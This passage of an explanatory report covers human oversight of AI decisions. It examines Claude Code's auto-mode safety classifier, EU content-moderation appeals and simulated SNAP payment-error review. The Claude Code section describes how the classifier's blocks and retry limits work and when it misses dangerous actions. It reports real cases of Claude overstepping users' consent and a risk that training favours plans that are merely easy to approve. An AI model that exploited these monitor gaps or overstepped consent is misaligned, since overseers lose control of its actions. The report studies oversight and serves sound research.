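The default has since spread beyond those plans. According to its release notes, Anthropic (2026) extended it on 25 September to developers who reach Claude through other companies' cloud services, and on 28 September to every plan and provider. These changes cover sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code. At the end of September, some unattended runs also began to start in auto mode, but Anthropic moved them back to manual mode on 16 October. Because nobody is present to approve actions in these runs, Claude Code in manual mode refuses any action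 that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for it in advance. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, also still start in manual mode. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most of its Claude apps would adopt the new default the following week on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

### Which actions reach a person

Claude Code applies fixed rules first and uses the classifier for what remains.

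| Action | What happens in auto mode |
|---|---|
| Reading files, or editing most files inside the project | runs without review |
| A specific command the user has approved in advance | runs without review |
| A command the user has asked to be consulted about | a person decides |
| Deleting a critical folder, such as the user's home folder | a person decides, and Claude Code refuses the command after two minutes without an answer |
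| Most other commands, web requests and changes outside the project | the classifier decides |

The classifier targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. By default it blocks deleting cloud data in bulk, releasing software to the public, and force-pushing, which overwrites a project's shared history. A user can lift most of these blocks by asking for the exact action. In an example from Anthropic, "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force push, but "force-push this branch" does.

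Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve data exfiltration, which means sending code, passwords or other sensitive data to an outside destination. A direct request from the user does not lift this block, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organisations can add other blocks that a user's request does not lift.

A blocked action first goes back to Claude, with the reason and an instruction to look for a safer method and not to work around the block. The user gets a notification and can allow a retry, but the session continues without waiting for them. Claude Code returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

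Those limits matter because every new attempt gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake. If it misses 11% of dangerous actions and its errors on successive attempts are independent, at least one of three attempts would get through about 30% of the time. The real figure is probably lower because attempts at the same goal tend to resemble each other.

Users seldom reach the limits by accident. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real actions by its own employees, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. At that rate, twenty blocks would take about 5,000 harmless actions. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block.

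### One dangerous command in each session

To compare the classifier with human approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. The classifier judged the same commands.

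The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier alone stopped 800 and the testers alone stopped 6. These figures imply that both stopped 137 and that about 110 got past both.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
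| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, or 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If people and the classifier had made their mistakes independently, people would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone, and a person would have had to consider every request.

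Inattentive reviewers can also make random audits misleading. If people this inattentive had audited the commands the classifier allowed, they would have reported 6 dangerous ones when there were 116, which would have made the classifier look almost twenty times safer than it was.

Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who got past 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue also explains only a small part of the failure, because testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

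Anthropic was testing its own product, and the results supported a change it wanted to make. The testers also had little at stake. A developer whose own files are at risk might look more carefully, and would know which folder holds the only copy of something. People also judge a case differently when nearly all the others have the same answer, which may have affected the results.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier stopped harmless commands in the study. Without those rates, the results can't rule out indiscriminate blocking, since someone who refused everything would have caught every dangerous command. Figures from real use suggest that the classifier didn't catch more dangerous commands just by blocking more often. Users reject about 3% of all requests, and the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in the employee sample.

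### When the classifier misreads consent

The commands in the tester study were clearly dangerous. An earlier internal test used 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped while working for Anthropic's employees. The classifier, which ran on an older model then, missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, one user had asked Claude to clean up a proposed code change but hadn't mentioned a force push. The classifier has to infer what such a request was meant to cover, which the user already knows.

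The 52 cases also differ in that each was an overstep somebody noticed, either an employee who refused the action at the time or someone who flagged it afterwards. They therefore compare the classifier with an attentive reviewer, whereas the tester study compared it with people clicking through requests. Anthropic likewise considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action.

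The number of misses also depends on how many interruptions Anthropic was willing to accept. The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and blocks when in doubt. The second reasons at more length about the actions the first one blocked.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real oversteps missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

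The second stage therefore released about a tenth of the oversteps after the first had blocked them. Anthropic could have sent such disagreements to the user, as other pipelines do. For every 10,000 harmless actions, the user would then get about 810 requests for approval. If there were also ten oversteps, about one of them would reach the user, who would probably approve it if they behaved like the testers.

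Neither stage sees Claude's explanations of what it is doing. Anthropic removed them so that Claude could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and the classifier did worse on the internal test when it could read them along with the results of Claude's actions. An AI's explanations can mislead people too. In Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment, reviewers who read the AI's reasoning more often agreed with it when it was wrong.

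Evidence from real use also favours auto mode, though less conclusively. In May and June 2026, Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users had chosen their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work, and an AI model did the grading. Anthropic also commissioned outside firms to test auto mode against deliberate attacks, and used the findings to strengthen it.

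### Approving a plan or a single command

Claude Code can also write a plan before it edits anything, and the user then approves the plan or asks for changes. By August 2026, users were approving 97% of requests for single actions but rejecting 39% of plans. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely.

The gap doesn't prove that on its own. Most single commands are harmless, so a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. Users can also reject a plan without having spotted a danger. The menu Anthropic describes has the option "No, keep planning", which a user might choose because they want a different design or have thought of something to add. Nobody in the tester study had to find a danger hidden in a plan.

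It still makes sense to ask people about plans. The user reviews a plan only once, it is in ordinary language, and the user knows better than any classifier whether it matches what they want. Suppose a developer asks Claude to remove old test accounts, and the plan is to delete every account that nobody has used for a year. The developer can see that this would include real customers. The same mistake would be much easier to miss in a database command halfway through a list of fifty requests.

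Plan approval also helps with the classifier's main weakness, because the hard question in most of its misses was what the user had agreed to. Actions still need to be checked, since an agent may depart from its plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research which found that experienced developers tend to treat a plan as a reliable guide to what the agent will do. It would be sensible for people to judge the goal and for the classifier to check whether each action stays within it.

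Some actions are still important enough to need a person's approval. A team can write an "ask" rule for an action such as publishing code, and Claude Code will then request approval each time without consulting the classifier. These rules route actions by stakes, but they match the wording of a command, so they can miss the same action written another way. Listing too many commands will also bring back approval fatigue.

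Without such rules, the classifier usually blocks a high-stakes action instead of asking the user about it. If Claude tries to release software to the public when the user hasn't requested it, the classifier blocks the release and Claude looks for something else to do. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the systems that run a live service, but they have to set up that review themselves.

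### Users see the false alarms

Auto mode shows users the harmless actions its classifier blocks by mistake, but not the dangerous ones it lets through. Suppose Claude attempts 10,000 harmless actions and 10 dangerous ones, and the classifier performs as it did in Anthropic's internal tests. It would block 40 harmless actions and about 8 dangerous ones, and let the other 2 run. About five-sixths of the user's list of blocked actions would then be false alarms. The 2 dangerous actions that ran would be in the session record, among nearly 10,000 others that nobody asked the user to check.

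A user who sees a false alarm can allow a retry, approve the command permanently or add the destination to a list of trusted services. If several blocks occur and the user has no such list, Claude Code offers to help write one. But a user who never learns that the classifier approved an action it should have blocked has no reason to make auto mode stricter. Everyday corrections will therefore tend to make it more permissive, even if each one is reasonable.

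Users can tighten the rules against dangers they foresee. If someone tells Claude not to publish any code, the classifier treats that as a reason to block attempts to publish. But the instruction can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space, so Anthropic recommends a permanent rule for anything that must never happen. The company has also added many types of action to the default block list in later releases.

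Anthropic's published results don't include a human review of randomly chosen actions that the classifier approved in customers' sessions. The sample of 10,000 employee actions measured false alarms, and the review of customers' sessions started with sessions that monitoring had already flagged. A random review would need to be large because dangerous actions are rare, and its reviewers would have to be much more attentive than the testers were.

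### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the way companies build AI agents makes people worse at overseeing them. A good overseer has to pay attention, understand the work and keep track of what the agent is doing, and using an agent makes all of this harder. The agent produces more than anyone can read, so people start to approve by habit. They also do less of the work themselves, so they lose practice and understand less of what they approve.

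The argument builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine can do, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator still has to take over in the rare cases the machine can't handle, which tend to be the hardest.

Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make the problem worse. If a developer counts each approval as a success, an agent earns the same reward whether the user checked its work or was too tired to check and approved it anyway. Training could then favour confident summaries and simple-looking plans that are easy to approve. They present this as a risk and don't show that it has happened. A chatbot trained against a confidence-based rule is under similar pressure, but to win over an overconfident judge rather than a tired user.

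They treat human attention as scarce and suggest that developers set clear limits on what an agent may do alone, group related actions for review, and have users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly work without AI. Employers could also plant known errors to see whether reviewers notice. Anthropic's tester study was a large test of this kind, and it revealed far more about human approval than the approval rate had.

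The tester study supports the claim that attention fades, but it covered single sessions and can't show whether people lose skills over months. Mitchell and colleagues' evidence of skill loss comes mostly from other uses of AI, such as writing essays with a chatbot, and from developers' accounts of their own experience. The study also suggests that breaks alone would achieve little, because even if they fully restored people to their early-session level, people would stop only about 17% of dangerous commands.

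The best reply to the argument, also based on Anthropic's figures, is that auto mode takes away very little real oversight. In the tester study, human approval on top of the classifier would have stopped six more commands out of 1,053. Without hundreds of nearly worthless approvals to make, people could have more attention for plans, finished code and the few actions that matter most. Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend limits on what agents may do alone and automatic checks wherever no judgment is needed, so on this view auto mode follows part of their advice.

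The reply holds only if people use the attention they save. Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep going without asking clarifying questions, which removes some of the moments when a person's judgment would be most useful. At Nuro, another company that uses Claude Code, agents work overnight and engineers review the finished changes in the morning. An engineer who has followed none of the work may find those changes harder to judge. Mitchell and colleagues point out that better tools alone can't restore lost skills.

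Anthropic's studies compared people and the classifier on single actions, so they can't show whether people who use auto mode become better or worse at the reviews they still do. Researchers could test this by planting a serious fault in a plan or a finished change, then comparing how often developers who had spent several months in auto mode and developers who had approved each action by hand catch it.

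## Content moderation in the European Union: users' appeals bring cases to people

Users of auto mode find out about blocked actions because they are running the session. People whose posts an AI judge removes from a social media platform have no comparable access to the moderation system, but European Union law lets them contest the decision, even if the judge's confidence was high.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

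Content moderation means finding posts that break the law or a platform's own rules, then removing them, showing them to fewer people or suspending the account. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) lets platforms automate all of this, but it gives users several rights afterwards:

- **Statement of reasons (Article 17).** The platform must tell the user which rule it applied, and whether it used automated means to detect the post or to decide the case. A copy without personal data goes into a public database.
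- **Complaints (Article 20).** The user has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. If the complaint shows that the post broke no rule, the platform must reverse its decision. Someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up.
- **Out-of-court settlement (Article 21).** The user can take the dispute to a certified independent body, but its decision does not bind the platform.
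- **Error rates (Articles 15 and 42).** Platforms must publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. Those with at least 45 million EU users must do so twice a year and for each official EU language.

Platforms must also decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means", as quoted in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. This requirement is weaker than a right to have a person study the case. A platform could arguably let an AI recommend an outcome and have a moderator confirm it, which risks the over-reliance on AI that reviewers showed in Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment.

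### One video, from upload to appeal

The European Commission's *Statement of reason details*, an entry in the public database, concerns a video posted on 8 May 2026. The platform acted against it in 29 countries under a misinformation rule covering hoaxes and misleading AI-generated content. According to the statement, automated measures detected the violation.

According to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), software removes near-identical copies of material already found to break the rules, and AI looks for new violations. In most cases, removal is automatic. In others, the AI selects a post for human review based on how severe the possible harm is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule.

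The platform then sends the uploader the statement of reasons. Suppose the video was satire and the uploader complains. The platform must review its decision, with staff involved, and restore the video if it broke no rule. If the platform refuses, the uploader can turn to an out-of-court body such as Appeals Centre Europe, which covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and three other platforms. Its decisions took 65 days on average in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026), so an uploader could win an appeal over an election video after the vote.

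Restoring the video corrects only that decision. Article 20 doesn't require the platform to retrain its AI on the reversal or adjust a threshold, so the system may remove the next satirical video too.

### How many decisions a person sees

The table gives EU figures for TikTok and Facebook. Precision is the share of automated removals that were right, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the automated systems caught.

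| | TikTok | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Items removed in six months | about 112 million (second half of 2025) | 23.8 million (first half of 2025) |
| Automated share | 93.8% | 81% |
| Stated precision, second half of 2025 | 97.6% | 96% |
| Stated recall, second half of 2025 | 93.8% | 52% |

TikTok's removals and automated share come from Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, and Facebook's come from Meta's report, which counts ads and Marketplace listings separately. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected the precision and recall figures in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* from the first reports to follow a common EU template. TikTok's total includes comments for the first time, which may explain much of the rise from the 27.8 million removals that TikTok (2025) reported for the previous six months.

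The share of removals that Facebook automates varies greatly by rule. According to calculations from Meta's figures, software made 99% of removals for spam and 94% for nudity, but 49% for hateful conduct and 15% for bullying. People still make most removals where a post's meaning depends on who is speaking to whom.

Public records do not always show clearly what role humans played. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation in their summary reports but marked none of their statements of reasons as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its statements as involving no automation, although it acted on most of the posts almost instantly. TikTok reported taking 259 million actions on its own initiative in its summary report, but 169 million in the database.

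The number of appeals still gives a rough estimate of the share of decisions that reach a person. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users have appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems since the Act took effect, and platforms reversed 30% of them. Spread evenly over two years, that is about 41 million appeals every six months. Eight large platforms sent 630 million statements of reasons to the database in the second half of 2025, so on these figures users appeal about one decision in fifteen.

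At that rate, people would have reviewed about 7 million of TikTok's 105 million automated removals on appeal. No person would have reviewed the other 98 million unless TikTok picked them for a quality check. The true share reviewed on appeal could be higher if appeals have grown over the two years, or lower because the 165 million include appeals to other platforms and the database misses some actions.

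TikTok's worldwide figures allow a second estimate of the share of automated removals that users appeal. In the last quarter of 2025, TikTok removed 175.3 million videos, 152.6 million of them automatically, and reinstated 8.4 million after further review, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. If 30% of appeals succeeded, users filed about 28 million appeals. These covered at most 18% of automated removals, since some may have concerned other removals. If only 15% succeeded, appeals covered at most 37%.

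### Why 30% is not the error rate

Users won 30% of their appeals, but this doesn't mean that platforms get 30% of decisions wrong. Let $e$ be the share of removals that are wrong, $a$ the share of wrong removals that users appeal, and $b$ the share of correct removals that they appeal. If reviewers decide every appeal correctly, the reversal rate is

$$r = \frac{e\,a}{e\,a + (1-e)\,b}$$

If users appeal correct and wrong removals equally often, a reversal rate of 30% means that 30% of removals are wrong. If they are ten times as likely to appeal a wrong removal, about 4% are wrong. The reversal rate alone can't distinguish these cases. Similarly, the districts that asked Texas to rescore essays chose which essays to submit.

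The reversal rate can also stay steady while the appeal system gets worse. The table uses invented numbers to show a platform that makes a million removals, first with an appeal button that is easy to find and then with one that is hard to find.

| | Easy to appeal | Hard to appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong removals | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Wrong removals appealed | 16,000 (40%) | 4,000 (10%) |
| Correct removals appealed | 38,400 (4%) | 9,600 (1%) |
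| Reversal rate | 29% | 29% |
| Wrong removals that stand | 24,000 | 36,000 |

Making appeals harder does not change the reversal rate, but it leaves 12,000 more errors uncorrected. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta did not give users compliant ways to report illegal content or challenge moderation decisions, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

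The stated error rates could have the same problem. Mobile Marketing Reads describes TikTok's 97.6% as the share of automated decisions "later confirmed as accurate". That is good evidence if reviewers checked a random sample. But if TikTok counts a removal as accurate unless someone successfully appeals it, mistakes count as accurate when users give up on contesting them. With one decision in fifteen appealed and 30% of those reversed, that method would give an error rate of 2%, close to TikTok's 2.4%. The match may be a coincidence, but it is a reason to ask how TikTok measured accuracy.

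### Posts that stay up

Someone whose post is removed gets a notice and has a reason to object. When a platform wrongly leaves a post up, the uploader has no reason to object, and the people the post harms may never see it. For example, a false rumour about a shopkeeper can circulate in a group the shopkeeper doesn't belong to.

Missed violations are far more common than wrongful removals, based on Facebook's stated precision and recall. For every 100 posts that break the rules, its automated systems catch 52, miss 48, and wrongly remove about two harmless posts. The uploader therefore has nothing to appeal in 48 of the system's roughly 50 errors. Moderators remove some of the 48 missed posts later, often because a user reports them.

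TikTok's recall of 93.8% looks much better, but it may measure something different. It equals the share of violating content that, according to Mobile Marketing Reads, automation dealt with before any person did. If the two are the same figure, it covers only violations that TikTok eventually found, and a hateful video that everyone missed would not lower it. TikTok's stated accuracy of 91.8% also suggests that the recall figure comes from a selected set of cases. If all three figures describe the same set, about 96% of its cases must have broken the rules, so it can have contained very few ordinary posts. By comparison, TikTok removes about 0.5% of uploads worldwide.

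Anyone can challenge a post that stays up. Article 16 lets any person or organisation notify a platform of content they consider illegal, and trusted flaggers, which are expert organisations approved by national regulators, get priority. Facebook received about 654,000 notices from users in the first half of 2025, and Meta's staff reviewed all of them, apart from repeats of the same complaint. About 19% led to a removal or restriction. Trusted flaggers sent only 401 notices, but 79% of theirs led to a removal. (Meta left out another 339 that it could not assign to Facebook or Instagram, none of which led to action.)

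These notices play a very small part in moderation. TikTok reported about 96,000 actions that followed Article 16 notices in the second half of 2025, or one for every 2,700 it took on its own initiative. The notice figures don't include users' reports that posts break a platform's rules.

Disputes about posts left up are rarer still outside the platforms. Appeals Centre Europe received nearly 5,000 eligible disputes of this kind in a year across all the platforms it covers. It reviewed the content in more than 2,100 cases and disagreed with the platform in 63% of them, compared with 52% of the nearly 600 removals it reviewed. The figure was 70% for posts reported as hate speech and 83% for TikTok alone.

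About half of the reviewed posts came from three organisations that campaign against hate speech. They look for clear violations, so neither the 63% nor the 30% is an error rate. The 63% does show that reporting a post is often not enough to get a correct decision. One of the three, the Slovak association digiQ, won 84% of its reviewed cases, most of them about hate speech in Slovak that automated filters had missed or the platform had never assessed. The three organisations catch errors that no individual user would pursue, but only on the subjects and in the languages they cover.

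### Automation and the quality of human review

The platforms' best argument for automation is the volume of posts. At one minute per video, checking everything people uploaded to TikTok worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 would have taken more than a million full-time reviewers, so automated detection is unavoidable. Checking only the videos TikTok removed would have taken about 6,000. A global company could plausibly employ that many, so the case for removing posts without any human check rests more on cost and speed than on feasibility.

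TikTok said that 96.3% of the content it removed for breaking its rules came down before any user reported it, according to Social Media Today. Speed matters here because a queue for human review would leave some of that content visible for hours. Facebook sends all Article 16 notices to people, and its median time to act on one was 9.2 hours.

Meta also argues that it can make automation more accurate. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* credits more targeted use of automated systems with reducing mistakes. But a platform can also make fewer wrong removals by removing less. Uddannelses- og Forskningsministeriet's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* reports a finding by the Danish group Digitalt Ansvar that Meta cut moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025, and attributes the cut to changes in Meta's policies. Fewer removals lead to fewer appeals, and the figure for wrong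 removals does not count any harmful posts that stay up as a result.

Critics doubt that human reviewers have the time or information to correct the AI. *TikTok continues to add users in EU* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that TikTok's moderation staff has shrunk significantly since 2024, while its EU audience grew to 189 million by mid-2026. Staff numbers alone don't show how well people review, since better automation could leave fewer cases for each moderator. Results from out-of-court disputes are more direct evidence, because the platforms had already had a chance to get those cases right. According to the Commission, out-of-court bodies together overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of the disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok that they closed in the first half of 2025. But users choose which disputes to pursue, and a reported post may have had only an automated check, so the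 figure doesn't isolate the quality of human review.

Even independent reviewers depend on platforms to send them the disputed content. Appeals Centre Europe made more than 10,200 decisions in the year to March 2026, and in 72% of them it ruled for the user by default because the platform had not supplied the content. In those cases, nobody checked whether the AI was right. The problem was worst for account suspensions, where Meta sent the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts.

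Winning after a full review may not change much either. The three campaign organisations obtained more than 1,000 decisions on posts left up, and Appeals Centre Europe knows of only a handful that platforms have carried out. In most cases where the centre agreed that a post broke the rules, the post is still online.

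## Payment reviews in US food assistance: checking the cases the AI did not flag

Appeals reveal only the errors that somebody contests. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households in the United States buy food, has a better way to find errors because it also checks cases that nobody has complained about. Every month, each state draws a random sample of households in the programme, and auditors work out how much each one should have received.

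*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) used these audit records to simulate a new check on payments. An AI would look for mistakes before the money went out, and people would review either only the cases it flagged or some unflagged cases as well. Neither an AI nor a human reviewer examined case files for the study, so the results depend on Chohlas-Wood's assumptions about the AI and the reviewers.

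### The 6% target

State caseworkers decide whether a household qualifies and how much it gets. A state's payment error rate is its overpayments plus its underpayments, divided by all the benefits it pays. Underpayments don't offset overpayments, and differences below a set amount ($56 in fiscal year 2024) don't count. The US Department of Agriculture announced in June that the national rate for fiscal year 2025 was 10.62%, or $10.1 billion (USDA 2026). Overpayments accounted for 9.28 percentage points of the rate, according to CBPP's *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families*.

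The federal government has always paid for the benefits themselves. Under a 2025 law, a state with an error rate of 6% or more must pay 5%, 10% or 15% of the cost, depending on the rate. The charges start in October 2027 for most states (Congressional Research Service, *Senate Committee Reports a Farm Bill*, 2026). A deal that agriculture leaders in Congress released on 6 December 2026 would give states two more years (Henderson, *Farm Bill Deal Delays SNAP Cost Shift to States by Two Years*, 2026).

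### Flags alone, or flags and ordinary review

In the simulated system, the AI compares the documents in a case file with what the caseworker entered and flags discrepancies, such as wages copied wrongly from a pay slip. It can't flag income from a job the applicant never mentioned, because nothing in the file would show it.

In the flags-only design, staff check only the AI's flags. In the combined design, they check all the flags and then search unflagged cases for errors, starting with those that a statistical model rates most likely to contain one. Chohlas-Wood compared both with a design without AI flags, in which staff search cases in order of risk.

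| Assumption | Checking an AI flag | Searching one part of a case, such as earned income |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Chance of correcting a real error | 80% | 50% |
| Errors within reach | the 80% of visible errors that the AI flags | any error in that part |

Chohlas-Wood created the flags from the errors that auditors had recorded, randomly leaving out a fifth of the visible ones and adding enough nonexistent errors that one flag in five is a false alarm.

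The study covered 48 states and the District of Columbia, and 27 of these jurisdictions started at or above 6%. Flags alone brought 19 of the 27 below 6%, risk-ordered review without AI brought 25, and the combined design brought 26. In the 25 jurisdictions that both review without AI and the combined design could bring below 6%, review without AI cost about seven times as much as the combined design at the median.

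Checking only the flagged cases got California below 6% with little staff time. In Massachusetts, staff checked every flagged case and the state was still above the target. Even when staff check every flag, this design corrects only about 64% of visible errors (80% of 80%) and none of the hidden ones.

The next table shows how many of the 27 jurisdictions get below 6% when one assumption changes.

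| | Flags only | Flags and ordinary review |
|---|---|---|
| Main assumptions | 19 | 26 |
| AI flags 60% of visible errors | 17 | 25 |
| AI flags all visible errors | 21 | 27 |
| Reviewers correct 60% of flagged errors | 17 | 24 |
| Reviewers correct all flagged errors | 21 | 27 |
| AI can see fewer kinds of error | 14 | 25 |
| AI can also see unreported information | 27 | 27 |

In the flags-only design, staff correct 48% of visible errors whether it is the AI or the reviewers that are weaker. In the combined design, weaker reviewers do more harm than a weaker AI, because ordinary review may still find an error the AI misses if the AI flags nothing else in the case. But once a case has a flag, even a false one, staff check only the flag. When Chohlas-Wood let staff also search the unflagged parts of flagged cases, all 27 jurisdictions got below 6%, though usually at a higher cost.

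The sevenfold saving is less certain than the number of jurisdictions. It falls to 3.5-fold if an ordinary search takes five minutes instead of ten, and to 2.8-fold if the search succeeds 80% of the time. The ten-minute estimate may well be too high. Chohlas-Wood cites one state where experienced staff checked both earned and unearned income in under five minutes, a job that takes 20 minutes in the simulation. At that speed the saving might be only about twofold. The study also leaves out the cost of building the AI.

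The starting error rates are probably also too low, because the public records exclude households that turned out to be ineligible. The simulated rates are generally a few points below the official ones, which makes the target easier to reach.

For oversight, the most doubtful assumption is that the AI misses visible errors at random. A real model would probably miss the same kind of error repeatedly, for instance by misreading one employer's pay slips. Ordinary review would find such errors only in cases that the risk model ranked high enough for staff to reach. Because staff pick unflagged cases by risk, the errors they find can't be used to estimate how many remain in the cases they skip. Chohlas-Wood could count the remaining errors only because auditors had already examined a random sample.

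### The audit behind the error rate

That audit is far more thorough than checking a flag. Auditors interview the household again and collect new information. *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance* (Bauer and Schanzenbach, 2026) cites a federal estimate of about nine hours per case. In fiscal year 2023, auditors reviewed 45,467 cases from a caseload of 22.2 million households, and federal staff then re-reviewed about a third of those cases.

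The samples are small given the penalties that now depend on them. Federal staff re-reviewed between 155 and 428 cases per state, and the 95% range around a state's error rate is typically 4.4 percentage points wide, while the penalty bands are 2 points wide. Bauer and Schanzenbach calculate that, on its 2023 figures, California could have owed nothing or more than $2 billion depending on which cases happened to be sampled.

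The payment error rate also doesn't count eligible families who are wrongly refused, because it covers only households that receive benefits. If AI flags made caseworkers quicker to turn away doubtful applicants, a state's error rate could fall even as more eligible families were refused.

These audits influence which cases people see later. Chohlas-Wood trained the risk model on audits from 2022 and 2023, so the auditors' findings helped set the order of review for 2024. In the simulation, a reviewer who checks an AI flag doesn't influence later reviews, because the correction changes one payment and doesn't retrain the AI.

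### Estimating the errors nobody saw

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, sets out how to combine an AI judge's scores with a limited number of human reviews. The design has two stages. The AI judge first scores all $N$ cases. People then review some of them, and whoever runs the study fixes each case's chance of review in advance. The estimate of the average score people would have given is

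$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \sum_{i \in S} \frac{y_i - f_i}{\pi_i}\right]$$

Here $f_i$ is the judge's score for case $i$, $y_i$ is the human score, $\pi_i$ is the chance of review, and $S$ is the set of cases that people reviewed. The first sum gives the judge's average score. The second corrects it using the differences between the human and judge scores, each divided by the case's chance of review. If that chance was 5%, the case counts 20 times because it represents about 20 similar cases.

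Over many random draws, the correction for each case averages $y_i - f_i$. Adding this to the judge's score $f_i$ gives the human score $y_i$. The estimate is therefore right on average even if the judge is poor, but a better judge makes it more precise.

This fails if a confident case has no chance of review. The case never enters the second sum, so the judge's score for it is not corrected, and reviewing more of the other cases doesn't help. Many pipelines have this gap. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, point out that conversations with a deployed AI often reach human graders because of a complaint or a flag, so the graded conversations are usually not a random sample with known chances of selection.

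Ignoring unequal chances of selection does similar harm to an estimate. Kawano and colleagues drew samples from a set of user-rated chatbot answers, making answers that users had rejected about twice as likely to be picked. They calculated average satisfaction as if every answer had been equally likely to be picked. The bias did not shrink as the samples grew, and the 95% ranges contained the true average much less than 95% of the time. Adding an AI's predictions didn't fix this, because the corrections to those predictions came from the same skewed sample.

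### A worked example

Suppose an AI judge decides 10,000 cases and its routing rule flags 2,000. People review all the flagged cases and find 400 wrong verdicts. They also review a random sample of 400 from the other 8,000 and find 12 wrong. In the formula, $f_i$ is the judge's estimate of the chance that its verdict on case $i$ is wrong, and $y_i$ is 1 if the reviewer finds the verdict wrong and 0 if not. The judge's estimates average 15% on flagged cases and are 1% on every unflagged case.

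| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Chance of review | 100% | 5% |
| Errors the judge expects in all cases | 300 | 80 |
| Errors the judge expects in the reviewed cases | 300 | 4 |
| Errors people find | 400 | 12 |
| Correction | 100 × 1 = 100 | 8 × 20 = 160 |
| Estimated errors | 400 | 240 |

Flagging found 400 of about 640 total errors, or about 62%. The shortcut of dividing 12 by 5% gives the same answer for the unflagged cases, 240 errors.

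A sample of 400 leaves a good deal of uncertainty. The variance formula in Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, gives a standard error for the number of unflagged errors of

$$8{,}000\sqrt{\frac{0.03 \times 0.97}{400}\left(1-\frac{400}{8{,}000}\right)} \approx 67$$

The 95% range is about 110 to 370 unflagged errors, so flagging found between 52% and 78% of all errors. This range is slightly too low because the sample contained only 12 errors, and an exact method gives roughly 125 to 415. Reviewing 1,600 unflagged cases instead of 400 would narrow the range to about 180 to 300 if the error rate stayed at 3%.

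Without the random sample, the team would know only about the 400 errors among the flagged cases. The other 8,000 verdicts could all be right or all be wrong, so flagging might have found anywhere from 5% to 100% of the errors. If the team used the judge's own estimate of 80 errors among those verdicts, it would conclude that flagging found 83%. A more overconfident judge that put its chance of error at 0.1% would raise that figure to 98%, even if the routing rule worked no better.

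The estimate also depends on the reviewers' accuracy. Inattentive reviewers miss errors, as in Anthropic's tester study, and false alarms can distort the estimate just as much when errors are rare. A reviewer who wrongly objects to 2% of correct verdicts would produce about eight false alarms in 400 cases, which would account for most of the 12. This makes the nine hours that a SNAP audit takes seem more reasonable, since a small, careful sample can be more useful than a large, hasty one.

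### How many reviews are enough?

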